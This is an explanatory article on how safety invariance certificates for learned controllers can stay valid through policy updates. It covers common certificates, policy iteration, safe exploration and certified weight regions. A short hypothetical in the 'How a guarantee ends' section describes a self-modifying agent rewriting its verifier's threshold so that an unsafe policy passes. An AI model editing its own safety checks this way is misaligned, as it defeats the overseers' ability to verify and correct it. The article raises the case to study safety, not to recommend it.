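# Keeping a safety invariance guarantee valid while the certified AI policy learns or modifies itself

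## What an invariance certificate guarantees, and how a policy change can void it

An invariance certificate is a mathematical proof that a system never leaves a safe set of states, or leaves it with at most a stated probability, however long it runs. Control engineers developed these proofs for machines such as robots and vehicles, where leaving the safe set once can cause a collision, and machine-learning researchers now use them for controllers learned from data. The proof covers one system acting under one policy, or rule of behaviour, so it may stop applying if further training, a software update or the system itself changes that policy.

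Both cases now matter in practice. Developers keep adjusting controllers after certifying and deploying them, because conditions change and more data comes in, and AI systems help build their successors. A safety proof for one version is of little use for the next unless some argument shows that the guarantee still holds.

### Policies, closed loops and invariant sets

A *policy* is the rule a controller or AI agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy and its environment form a *closed loop*, in which the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy responds to that state.

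The *safe set* contains the states that the designer permits, but a system in one of these states may be unable to avoid leaving the set. For example, a car two metres from a wall and heading for it at speed is still on the road, but no steering or braking will keep it there. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call such a state irrecoverable. A proof therefore has to find an *invariant set*, a region within the safe set that the closed loop never leaves once inside. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the largest one for a simulated car on a race track. At higher speeds, the region's boundary is farther from the edges of the track because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

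Invariance comes in two kinds, and a change of policy affects them differently. A set is *control invariant* if, from each state in it, some available action keeps the next state inside. It is *forward invariant* under a particular policy if, from each state in it, the action that policy takes keeps the next state inside. Control invariance depends only on the environment and the available actions, so it survives any change of policy. This is why a *safety filter*, a component that replaces any proposed action that would break the certificate's condition, can leave the policy free to change. Forward invariance also depends on the policy, so it must be established again for each new policy.

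Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every possible trajectory forever. A certificate avoids this by using a function that assigns a number to each state, plus a condition on a single step. If the condition holds at every state where it is required, then by induction the guarantee holds for all later steps, which makes it an *indefinite-horizon guarantee*. For continuous-time systems, a theorem of Nagumo shows that checking the boundary of the set is enough. A discrete-time system can jump over the boundary from well inside the set, so the condition has to hold at every state in the set.

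### One system, many policies

Take a system whose state is a single number x. Its next state x' is

x' = 1.2x + u,

where u is the action. With no action the state grows by 20% a step. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and the policy is u = −kx, where the constant k sets how hard the controller pushes back. Putting the policy into the equation gives the closed loop

x' = (1.2 − k)x.

With k = 0.7 the state halves at each step, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. With k = 0.1 the state grows by 10% at each step, and from x = 0.5 it leaves the safe set on the eighth step. The safe set is invariant exactly when |1.2 − k| ≤ 1, or 0.2 ≤ k ≤ 2.2. At k = 0.2 the state stays constant, and at k = 2.2 it flips sign at each step without changing magnitude. Above 2.2 the controller overcorrects by more at each step.

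The size of x never grows for any k in the range, so x² is a certificate for all of these policies at once, called a *common certificate*. A designer who has proved this once does not need to prove it again when k changes from 0.7 to 0.9.

### Three certificates and their one-step conditions

A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step outside the target. In the example, V(x) = x² works for k = 0.7, because V(x') = 0.25·V(x). Since V never rises, a trajectory that starts with V at most c stays within that bound, so the set of states where V is at most c is invariant. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, compare V to a generalised energy, because a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. The certificate therefore proves that the state converges to the target, as well as proving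 safety. Requiring convergence excludes some safe policies. At k = 0.2 and k = 2.2, x² stays constant, so the safe set is invariant but the state does not converge to the target.

A *barrier function* h drops the demand for convergence. It has to meet three requirements, here in the form that Luo and Ma give them:

- h is at least 0 at every starting state;
- h is below 0 at every unsafe state;
- if h is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 after one step.

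By induction h never turns negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the example h(x) = 1 − x² meets all three for every k from 0.2 to 2.2, the two end values included. Every Lyapunov function yields barrier functions through its level sets, as Dawson and colleagues point out. (They use the opposite sign, with h at most 0 on the safe side. The content is the same.)

Neither certificate works well when the system is random. Suppose a coin toss at each step adds 0.8x to the state or subtracts 0.8x from it. With k = 0.7, each step multiplies the state by 1.3 or −0.3. A long enough run of 1.3s carries any nonzero starting state out of the safe set, so no barrier function can exist for such a state. But long runs are rare, and a *supermartingale certificate* bounds their probability. Its value may go up or down on any step, as long as its expected value never rises.

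Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, give the usual four conditions for a function V to guarantee safety with probability p. V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. Wherever V is at or below 1/(1 − p), its expected value after one step is no higher than its current value. For p = 0.99, that upper level is 100. Dividing V by 100 gives a more readable version, in which V starts at 0.01 or less and must reach 1 before anything unsafe can happen.

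The chance of ever failing is then at most 1%. The argument is the same as for a gambler who starts with one cent, cannot borrow, plays only games that are fair or unfavorable to her, and goes home once she holds a dollar. No game raises her average holdings, so on average she ends with at most one cent. If she reaches a dollar with probability q, those outcomes alone contribute q dollars to the average, and the other outcomes cannot offset this because her holdings are never negative. Hence q is at most 1/100. The argument does not depend on the number of rounds, so the bound has no time limit.

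By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process whose expected value never rises has a probability of ever reaching a level λ that is at most its starting value divided by λ. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), the first barrier certificates for random systems over unlimited time used this inequality.

In the example, V(x) = x² works. The average of 1.3² and 0.3² is 0.89, so the expected value of V falls by 11% a step. A system that starts at |x| = 0.1 has V = 0.01, so its chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most 1%. From |x| = 0.5 the bound is 25%. The bound is valid but loose. The actual chance of leaving from 0.1 is a little over 0.2%, and the most likely way out is nine growing steps in a row at the very start, which has probability 1 in 512. The coin toss also reduces the range of policies that x² covers, because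 the expected value of V does not rise only for k from 0.6 to 1.8, compared with 0.2 to 2.2 without the disturbance.

The supermartingale certificate has two limits that matter later. First, it cannot promise safety with probability exactly 1, because 1/(1 − p) is then infinite. Mallik and Žikelić recommend an ordinary barrier function for that case. Second, it does not allow the expected value of V to rise at all. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) relaxes this condition, letting the expected value rise by up to c at each step. If V starts at γ or less, the bound on the probability of failure within T steps becomes γ + cT. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 2% after 100 steps and 100% after 9,900 steps, when it no longer guarantees anything. Sometimes the growing bound reflects a real risk and not just a limitation of the method.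 If the disturbance in the example were a random push drawn from a bell curve whose width did not shrink with x, the system would have some minimum chance of leaving the safe set at every step, and would eventually leave it with certainty.

### Certificates for policies that learn

Anyone can check the conditions by hand for x' = 1.2x + u. When the policy is a neural network, researchers usually train a second neural network as the certificate, and it is less clear whether that certificate meets the conditions.

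Luo and Ma's algorithm starts from a policy that is safe but useless, then repeats four steps: collect data with the current policy, fit a model of the environment, train a barrier function for that policy under that model, and improve the policy while keeping it within the barrier's conditions. They report no safety violations during training on simulated tasks with two to four state variables, whereas earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent performance. They also state that they do not aim for end-to-end formal guarantees, because steps in the loop rely on optimisation and on uncertainty estimates with no worst-case assurance. The loop trains the barrier function towards meeting the conditions but does not prove that it meets them.

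*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) surveys methods in which a policy learns by trial and error and a certificate is supposed to keep the trials safe. Since 2017 the field has moved from methods that use a model of the environment to model-free methods, and since 2022 the most active area has been the combination of Lyapunov and barrier functions. Methods that use a model mostly give strict guarantees, while model-free methods mostly give probabilistic ones. Some popular methods don't guarantee invariance at all, because they only cap the expected total cost of violations, and a policy can meet that cap on average while individual trajectories leave the safe set.

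The review reports learned certificates on benchmark tasks with roughly 50 to 100 state variables, but the verification loops that search for counterexamples and retrain typically handle no more than 12. Most of the larger certificates have therefore not been checked this way.

Of the open problems that Kushwaha and Biron list, the most relevant to changing policies is whether a learned certificate remains valid away from its training data. The certificate may meet its conditions only on the states seen in training. A new policy usually visits new states, so a policy update can take the system outside the region that the old evidence covers.

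### How a guarantee ends

The theorems behind all three certificates assume a closed loop with a fixed policy. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* before proving their theorem. Changing the policy can void the guarantee in several ways.

The simplest way a policy change can void the guarantee is that no certificate exists for the new policy. Training that penalises control effort pushes k down, and once k falls below 0.2 the set is no longer invariant, so neither x² nor any other function can be a certificate. Testing may not reveal this. From x = 0.01 with k = 0.1, the state reaches only about 0.45 after forty steps and crosses 1 on the forty-ninth, so a tester who stopped at forty would report a safe run.

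A hand-over, in which one policy and its certificate replace another while the system keeps running, can fail even when each policy has a valid certificate. Suppose the old policy is k = 0.2, which keeps any state in the safe set where it is, and the new one is k = 0.7 with a weaker motor, so that u can never exceed 0.1 in size. The new policy's invariant set is |x| ≤ 0.5. If the switch comes while x = 0.8, the next states are 0.86, 0.932 and 1.018, and the system leaves the safe set on the third step. Both proofs were correct, but the second covered only starts within |x| ≤ 0.5. Had the old policy been the full-strength k = 0.7, one more step under it would have brought the state to 0.4 and made the switch safe. This is the idea behind a *dwell time*, a minimum number of steps for which a policy must stay in use before another may replace it.

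Small probabilities of error add up over repeated policy changes. Suppose a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed changes, lets through a bad policy 1% of the time, independently at each update. The chance that it has let through at least one bad policy is 63% after 100 updates and over 99% after 500. Žikelić and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that certify each action with some probability of error. The error accumulates from state to state, so these methods do not suit long or unlimited horizons. A supermartingale certificate avoids this problem for a single policy because its 1% error probability covers the whole run. But if each new version of the policy gets a fresh certificate with its own 1%, the error accumulates across versions.

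A guarantee can also end because the *world model*, the mathematical description of the environment that the certificate relies on, stops being accurate. Here the world model is the number 1.2. If wear or a heavier load raises the true value to 1.8, the safe range of k becomes 0.8 to 2.8, and the unchanged policy k = 0.7 now gives growth of 10% a step, as k = 0.1 did before. Policy changes make this more likely, since a new policy may drive the system into conditions that the model's builders never measured.

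In all of these cases, someone outside the system can still redo the check and find the fault. An agent that modifies itself might also change the checker. Suppose the agent proposes its own values of k, and a *verifier*, a gate that accepts a proposal only when it has a proof, tests whether k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. If the agent can rewrite the verifier's code, it can change 0.2 to 0, and the verifier will then accept k = 0.1. The theorem about x² is still true, but nothing now ensures that the agent's policy meets its conditions. Whether the agent would leave the verifier alone is a question about its *reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable with respect to a feature, such as its goal or a safety constraint, if it would choose to keep that feature when able to rewrite itself.

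## Updating the policy only in ways one certificate already covers

The simplest way to keep a guarantee when the policy changes is to allow only changes that the existing proof covers. In the example x' = 1.2x + u, with x² as the common certificate, a learning algorithm can move k anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2. Nobody has to judge whether a new k is an improvement or whether the data behind it were representative. A bad update may make the controller slower or more expensive to run, but it cannot take the system out of the safe set. The main advantage of this approach is that the safety proof doesn't depend on the quality of the learning algorithm.

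### Why switching does not affect a common certificate

A separate safety proof for each policy is not enough if the system can switch between policies. For example, suppose a system's state is a pair of numbers (a, b), which policy A moves to (2b, 0) and policy B moves to (0, 2a). Either policy alone brings any state to (0, 0) within two steps. Policy A keeps the state inside the rectangle where |a| ≤ 2 and |b| ≤ 1 if it starts there, and policy B does the same for the rectangle where |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 2. But if the policies alternate, starting with B at (1, 0), the state goes to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and the nonzero number keeps doubling. The guarantee fails at (0, 2), where A takes over in a state that is inside B's rectangle but outside A's.

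A common certificate preserves invariance when the policy changes, as long as every policy used belongs to a fixed set Π of admissible policies. The certificate is a barrier function h such that, from any state where h ≥ 0, one step under any policy in Π leads to a state where h ≥ 0. If the system starts where h ≥ 0, then by induction h never becomes negative, whichever policy in Π is used at each step.

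The argument doesn't depend on which policy is running, how long it has been in use, or why it was chosen. The policy can therefore change at every step, at random, in response to the system's whole history, or on the advice of an adversary. Every switch is safe without a dwell time because the old and new policies share the same invariant set. The condition also applies to one state and one action at a time, so it covers a policy that copies one member of Π in some states and another member elsewhere.

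The guarantee still requires every update to stay inside Π and the world model to stay accurate. In the example, Π is an interval of values of k, so comparing two numbers is enough to check an update. For a neural network, finding a region of parameters with the same property is much harder.

### The same argument for random systems

For a random system, the common certificate is a supermartingale certificate V whose one-step condition holds for every policy in Π. Just before step t, the learning algorithm has chosen a policy based on the history so far. Given that history, the policy is fixed and only the next disturbance is random, so the expected value of V after the step is no higher than its current value. This holds at every step, so V is a supermartingale along the whole run, even when the policy changes, and Ville's inequality applies as it does to a single policy.

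In the coin-toss version of the example, the 1% bound for a system that starts at |x| = 0.1 therefore applies to all versions of the policy combined, however many times k changes, as long as k stays between 0.6 and 1.8.

In the random case, the learning algorithm must also have no advance information about the disturbance. Suppose it could see each coin toss before choosing k. It could pick k = 0.6 when the toss is about to add 0.8x, and k = 1.8 when the toss is about to subtract 0.8x. The state would then grow in magnitude by a factor of 1.4 at every step, changing sign in the second case. Both values of k are admissible, but a system that starts at 0.1 is certain to leave the safe set on the seventh step. So "whatever evidence" means any evidence about the past. If the algorithm has a signal that predicts the disturbance, the world model has to include that signal.

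### Getting certificates from the cost of the current policy

This approach requires finding a certificate that covers more than one policy. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) credit Perkins and Barto (2002) with the first study of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error. Perkins and Barto's agent learned to switch between several safe policies, and a Lyapunov function guaranteed the stability of the closed loop. Chow and colleagues object that the Lyapunov functions were hand-crafted, with no general recipe for designing them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, object that it is unclear how to find the safe policies.

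Control theory already had a way to generate certificates automatically for one class of problems. In 1968 Kleinman published a method of *policy iteration* for linear systems with quadratic costs, which alternates two steps. The first computes the total future cost of the current policy from every state. The second forms the next policy by choosing, in each state, the action that minimizes total cost if the current policy takes over afterwards. The old policy's total cost is a Lyapunov function for the new policy.

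In the example, let each step cost x² + u². Under u = −kx the total future cost from x is Px², where

P = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

For k = 0.7 this gives P = 1.49/0.75 ≈ 1.99. The total cost from x equals the cost of this step plus the total cost from the next state, so the old policy satisfies

x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² = Px².

The improvement step picks the u that minimizes x² + u² + P(x')². The old action made this sum equal to Px², so the new action makes it at most Px², which means P(x')² ≤ Px² − x² − u². The old cost function Px² therefore falls at every step under the new policy, except at x = 0, as a Lyapunov function must. It also falls under the old policy, so it is a common certificate for both.

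The minimising action is u = −k'x with k' = 1.2P/(1 + P) ≈ 0.80. Each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k, and this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.40. A second round gives k ≈ 0.794, which matches the optimal value to four decimal places. The factor rises slightly, to 0.406, because the optimal policy does not have to converge fastest.

With only one state variable, every cost function is a multiple of x², so x² would have been a certificate for every policy. With several state variables, the cost function changes shape from one round to the next, and the first cost function need not be a certificate for the third policy. The guarantee still holds because costs never rise from one policy to the next. *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Pang, Bian and Jiang, 2020) restates Kleinman's theorem that if the first policy stabilises the system, so does every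 later one, and the costs fall from round to round towards the optimum. (Kleinman worked in continuous time, but the derivation above does not depend on that.) At a switch, the new policy's total cost from the current state is at most the old policy's. So the current cost function, evaluated at the current state, falls while each policy is in use and cannot rise at a switch. Its value therefore never exceeds the starting value, and the state never leaves the region where the optimal cost is at most that starting value. In the example, a system that starts at x = 0.5 stays within |x| ≤ 0.504, however many rounds there are and whenever the switches happen.

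For nonlinear systems, the improvement step can fail because its minimisation may have no solution. Granzotto, Lindamulage De Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Policy iteration*, construct an example of this. They prove that each new policy keeps the system stable under certain conditions, including that the minimisation has a solution in every round. Their modified algorithm guarantees a solution under mild conditions, but they leave its practical implementation to future work.

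### When the cost function is only an estimate

The proof above used the exact cost, but a learning system usually estimates its costs from data. The example tolerates large errors in that estimate. The next policy is k' = 1.2P/(1 + P), computed with the estimated P. This is always below 1.2, and it is above 0.2, as stability requires, whenever the estimate is above 0.2, which is about a tenth of the true value. Overestimates are therefore harmless for stability. An estimate of 0.15, however, gives k' ≈ 0.16, and the state then grows by about 4% a step because the estimate puts too low a cost on large states.

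Pang and colleagues prove that any stabilising first policy has a positive error tolerance, whose size depends on that policy. If the errors in every round stay below this tolerance, all later policies stabilise the system and their costs end up close to the optimum. The paper also shows that the method works from recorded trajectories of a system whose equations are unknown, provided outside disturbances are small. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with two state variables, every policy was stabilising, both at a low level of disturbance and at one fifty times higher, and the gap to the optimum grew with the disturbance.

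For a system that keeps running while its policy changes, this result is weaker than it looks. Pang and colleagues note that errors can break the steady fall in costs that the hand-over argument depended on. Policies A and B above are each stable, yet alternating between them is disastrous. So with estimated costs, each policy is safe to run for a long time, but rapid switching needs a separate safety argument.

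*Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Meng, Wang and Zhao, 2025) presents an algorithm that estimates a local model while the system runs and can start from a policy that does not stabilise the system. The paper proves that the algorithm reaches a stabilising policy after enough rounds, but the policies before that point have no such guarantee. The method therefore suits cases where a failure during learning is acceptable, or where the early rounds take place in simulation.

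### A budget for expected cost

Chow and colleagues extended the idea from stability to a limit on harm. They use a *constrained Markov decision process*, a task with random outcomes in which each state x has a harm cost d(x) as well as the ordinary cost. Episodes end within a bounded number of steps, and the policy must keep the expected total harm over an episode, from a fixed starting state, within a budget.

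Their method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. From it they construct a function L, which works like an allowance: L(x) is what the agent may still expect to spend from state x onwards. It has to be zero at the end of the episode, at most the budget at the start, and in every state in between it has to satisfy

d(x) + (expected L after one step) ≤ L(x)

under the baseline policy. In words, the allowance in each state covers the harm there and the allowance that the agent will need next.

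A policy is admissible if it satisfies the same inequality in every state. We can show that every admissible policy meets the budget by applying the inequality repeatedly. The starting allowance is at least the harm in the first state plus the expected allowance in the second. That expected allowance is at least the expected harm in the second state plus the expected allowance in the third, and so on to the end of the episode. The starting allowance is therefore at least the expected total harm. Here too, the argument does not require the same policy at every step, so the agent can switch among admissible policies within an episode.

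The baseline's expected harm is a valid L, but it admits few policies because it leaves no room for more expected harm than the baseline's. Chow and colleagues therefore add a small extra allowance in each state, as large as the budget permits. They find it by linear programming or, in the simplest version, by dividing the unused budget evenly over the expected number of steps. For instance, if the budget is 5, the baseline's expected harm is 2, and an episode lasts 100 steps on average, the extra allowance is (5 − 2)/100 = 0.03 per step. In every state, the new policy may choose actions that raise the next state's expected allowance by up to 0.03 above what the baseline's actions would give.

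After choosing the best admissible policy, the algorithm makes it the new baseline, computes a new L, and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that if one policy meets the budget, the next one does too, at no higher ordinary cost. Unlike in Kleinman's method, the new L only has to fit the budget at the starting state, and it may be larger than the old one in other states. The proof therefore covers updates between episodes, but an update during an episode could give the agent a larger allowance than it had left.

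The guarantee is also weaker than invariance because, like other caps on expected cost, it limits only an average. Chow and colleagues show how to get closer to invariance. If d is 1 in hazardous states and 0 elsewhere, and the budget is below 1, the budget also bounds the probability of reaching a hazard during the episode. But that bound applies to each episode separately, so the risk accumulates over episodes, as it does over separately certified versions of a policy.

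They tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent travels to a goal and incurs one unit of harm each time it crosses an obstacle. When the model of the grid was known, their version of policy iteration met the budget and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Older methods that replace the budget with a stricter limit were also safe but barely improved on the initial policy. The standard alternative, which adds a penalty for harm to the objective, came close to the best return but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became denser. In further tests, the agent did not know the model and used neural networks, starting from a random policy. Once the new method had found a safe policy in these runs, all its later policies were safe. The proof does not guarantee this result, because it assumes an exact L and the networks only approximate it.

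Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, adapted the method to robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as speeds. This setting has infinitely many states, each with its own inequality. One version of their algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters and replaces the inequalities with a single condition on their average over sampled states. Another corrects each action, which makes it a form of safety filter. They claim that the policy nearly satisfies the budget if the neural networks' errors are ignored.

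On simulated running and collecting tasks, harm quickly settled below the limit. On a simulated navigation task, where harm was the energy of collisions, every method tested ended above the limit, including the paper's own. The paper attributes this to approximation errors, the randomness of the task and a limit it considers too strict. One of the trained policies then controlled a real robot over 500 metres of an office. It avoided furniture and people, although it wobbled in a way that it had not in simulation. This is encouraging, but 500 metres is very little evidence about rare failures, and the proof no longer applied.

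### Learning the dynamics inside a safe level set

Chow and colleagues limit expected harm, while Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the stronger goal of a set that the system never leaves, when part of the dynamics is unknown. They combine a rough physics model with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar for each state and action. The error bars shrink near where the system has collected data.

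The certificate is a Lyapunov function v, which the theory takes as given. For each state and action, the algorithm computes the highest value v could take after one step, given any dynamics within the error bars. If that worst case is below the current value of v, the action is safe to take in that state. The algorithm then looks for the policy whose actions pass this test throughout the largest possible *level set*, a region where v is at most some number c. Suppose the growth factor 1.2 in the example is unknown and the error bars put it between 0.9 and 1.5. Then x² is certain to fall only for k between 0.5 and 1.9. Once data narrow the factor to between 1.15 and 1.25, the range widens to 0.25 to 2.15.

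A computer cannot test infinitely many states, so the algorithm tests a grid of points and requires v to fall by a margin at each. The dynamics, the policy and v all have limits on how fast they can change across states, so a large enough margin at a grid point guarantees that v also falls at all the states around it.

To collect data, the algorithm chooses the state and action with the widest error bars, considering only states inside the level set and actions whose worst-case next state is also inside it. The exploratory action may increase v for one step, but the system remains in the set, and the current policy then brings it back towards the target. The algorithm uses the new data to update the model, the policy and the size of the level set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the system never leaves the true safe region during this process. They also prove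 that exploration eventually covers everything an ideal explorer with nearly exact knowledge of the dynamics could have shown to be safe with the same v.

The guarantee holds with a stated probability that covers all rounds of learning together. The proof assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error bars contain the true dynamics simultaneously for all states, actions and amounts of data. No later update can fail if the error bars do contain the true dynamics, but otherwise the proof gives no protection in any round.

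Because v stays the same, the old and new level sets are nested, so a new policy with a larger c can safely take over anywhere in the old set. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that if an update produces a smaller c, the system can go back to the previous policy.

They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a limited motor, which cannot recover once the pendulum tilts beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction, and the policy designed for it was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, a neural-network policy performed much better and had a larger safe region, which lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell. For this test they used narrower error bars than the theory requires, which they found more efficient. They say the result then holds with high probability for each state separately but not for all states jointly,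 so the theorem's full guarantee does not apply to this run. The grid also becomes unworkable as the number of state variables grows, and the pendulum has only two, its angle and its speed.

### Updates that preserve stability but break a robustness bound

The stability proofs rely on the ordinary cost growing without limit as the policy approaches the edge of the stable range. In the example, that edge is k = 0.2, and the total cost per unit of x² goes from 52 at k = 0.21 to about 520 at k = 0.201. An algorithm that always lowers the cost, in small enough steps, can never reach the edge, however it picks its direction, because it would have to pass through much higher costs on the way.

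Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, show that the fact fails when the closed loop must also satisfy a cap on its *H∞ norm*, the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance. The cap guarantees that the system remains stable when the model is somewhat wrong.

Suppose the example has to keep this factor, measured on the state and action together, below 2. The admissible range of k then shrinks to about 0.86 to 1.36. Kleinman's method, started from k = 1, moves to k ≈ 0.81 in its first round. The new policy is stable and has a lower cost, but its amplification factor rises from 1.77 to 2.11. The old cost function certified only stability, not the limit on amplification.

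Putting the cap into the cost function does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that costs of this type can stay finite right up to the edge of the admissible range. In the example, such a cost is about 2.64 at k = 0.86, compared with 2.19 at the best k. The cost no longer keeps the policy inside the range, so a step that lowers it may carry the policy across the edge.

The Gauss–Newton method and the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient, still keep every policy within the cap as long as the step size is below a fixed limit. At its largest permitted step, the Gauss–Newton method is the counterpart of policy iteration for this problem. In the example, that step moves k from 0.87, just inside the edge, to about 1.03. Zhang and colleagues reuse Kleinman's idea in their proof. They slightly change the matrix that certifies the old policy and show that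 the result certifies the new one. They have no such proof for the plain policy gradient, but they have not shown that it is unsafe either, and they describe the question as open.

### The price

Any certificate excludes some policies, and a stronger guarantee generally excludes more. In the coin-toss example, a designer can choose among several certificates, each bounding the probability that a system starting at x = 0.1 ever leaves the safe set.

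| Certificate | Bound on the probability of ever leaving | Values of k covered |
|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 10% | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| x² | 1% | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| x⁴ | 0.01% | about 0.82 to 1.58 |

Some of these exclusions are correct. The policy k = 0.7 is missing from the last row because its actual chance of leaving is a little over 0.2%. The method also excludes some policies that meet the bound. With k = 0.58 the chance of leaving is about 0.9%, within the 1% bound from x², but x² does not cover that policy.

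Berkenkamp and colleagues find the largest safe region for the Lyapunov function they start with, but a different function might have allowed a larger region and a better policy. Kleinman's method avoids this limitation by replacing the certificate in each round. It reaches the optimal policy, but only for linear systems with quadratic costs and a known model.

Chow and colleagues also replace the certificate in each round, and prove that the best policy is admissible if the baseline is already close enough to it. On their grid, with a budget of 5 and episodes of up to 200 steps, the condition requires the baseline's action probabilities to be within about 0.00006 of the best policy's in every state, even if the baseline causes no harm. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to check, and report that their algorithms often come close to the best policy without it.

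That is not guaranteed, however, because the algorithm could get stuck. Once a policy has used its whole budget, the extra allowance is zero, and no state may become riskier than under the current policy. Suppose the agent uses the budget on one shortcut when another, equally risky, would save more time. Switching to the second shortcut would leave the total risk unchanged, but it would raise the risk in the states near that shortcut, so the certificate does not allow it.

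## Restricting learning to a certified region of the policy's parameters

Keeping a single number such as k within its admissible range is easy, but a neural network has thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and their safe settings form a region with no simple shape. Several recent methods look for a simpler region inside it and prove in advance that every setting there is safe. Training then runs as usual, except that whenever a step takes the weights outside the certified region, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point inside it, an operation called *projection*.

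### A box of safe weights

Suppose the controller for x' = 1.2x + u is a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, so that u = −kx with k = w₁w₂. The weights are safe when k lies between 0.2 and 2.2, which gives a region with curved edges. A designer can certify a box inside this region. If both weights stay between 0.45 and 1.48, k stays between 0.2025 and 2.1904, so every network in the box keeps the system in the safe set. If a training step proposes the weights 1.6 and 0.9, projection onto the box changes them to 1.48 and 0.9, even though the proposed weights were safe (k = 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44). The box excludes many safe settings, but checking whether weights lie in it takes only two comparisons per weight.

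Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a *local invariant domain*, meaning a connected set of weight settings that contains the current one and throughout which a stated requirement holds. Here "invariant" refers to the requirement, not to a set of states that a system never leaves. Their requirement is that the network's average score on one kind of data, such as its error rate, stays below a limit. The guarantee holds whatever the training algorithm does, even if an adversary picks the new training data.

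To check a box, the method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The ranges of the first layer's weights give a range for each of that layer's outputs, those give ranges for the second layer, and so on through the last layer. If the worst output in the final range meets the requirement, every network in the box meets it. The check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

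The check is sound because the computed ranges are never too narrow. They are often too wide, though, because the arithmetic treats each occurrence of a weight as if it could vary independently. If w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2w − w does too, but the arithmetic gives 0.7 to 1.3. The excess grows from layer to layer. Even with exact bounds, each weight can vary less in a deeper network. With ten weights in a row instead of two, each weight in the example could range only from about 0.86 to 1.08. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of deep networks may become effectively frozen.

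The search for a box starts from the current weights and widens the ranges allowed for them, with a penalty that grows whenever the requirement fails. A separate check at the end certifies the result. The largest box is often not the most useful one, because the search tends to widen the ranges of weights that barely affect the output. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then, with its weights kept inside the box, two more. Accuracy on the second task averaged 0.20 with the plain search. It rose to 0.73 when the algorithm used a small sample of the new digits to decide which weights to freeze, and froze 82.5% of them. Without that sample, the best result was 0.39. How useful a box is therefore depends on what the network will have to learn next, which the designer may not know.

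The guarantee is also partly statistical, because it covers all data of a certain kind but is checked on a finite sample. With 1,000 fresh examples and a 1% chance of error, the standard correction is about 4.8 percentage points, so a box certified at 95% accuracy on the sample guarantees about 90% in general. In the paper's tests with language models, the box covered only a linear layer on top of the frozen models, so the results do not extend to changes inside those models.

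### SafeAdapt: certifying the action in every dangerous state

An updated policy may visit states that a fixed dataset does not cover, so average accuracy on that dataset is not enough to certify it. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by certifying the policy's choice in every state where a wrong action is possible, whether or not the policy visits that state.

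The method needs a labelling function and a policy that already acts safely on an original task. The function marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. A state with at least one unsafe action is *safety-critical*. In every safety-critical state, the policy's most probable action must be safe.

This requirement is either met or not, so it gives a search algorithm no gradient to follow. SafeAdapt replaces it with a smooth quantity, the total probability that the policy assigns to the safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability is more than m/(1 + m), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + m). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + m), so none of them can be the policy's top choice. With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75.

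SafeAdapt applies one threshold to all states, M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state. Since m/(1 + m) grows with m, the number of safe actions in a given state, this threshold is high enough for every state.

When the total probability of the safe actions is below the threshold, it does not determine whether the policy's top choice is safe, as Anisimov and colleagues show with an example. If a policy gives two safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one 0.40, the total is 0.60 and the top choice is safe. If the probabilities become 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total rises to 0.61 but the top choice is unsafe. An algorithm that only increased the total could therefore make the policy less safe, so the search has to enforce the threshold.

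SafeAdapt then uses the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues to find a large box around the trained weights in which the total stays above the threshold in every safety-critical state. While the policy learns a new task, SafeAdapt clips the weights to this box after every step.

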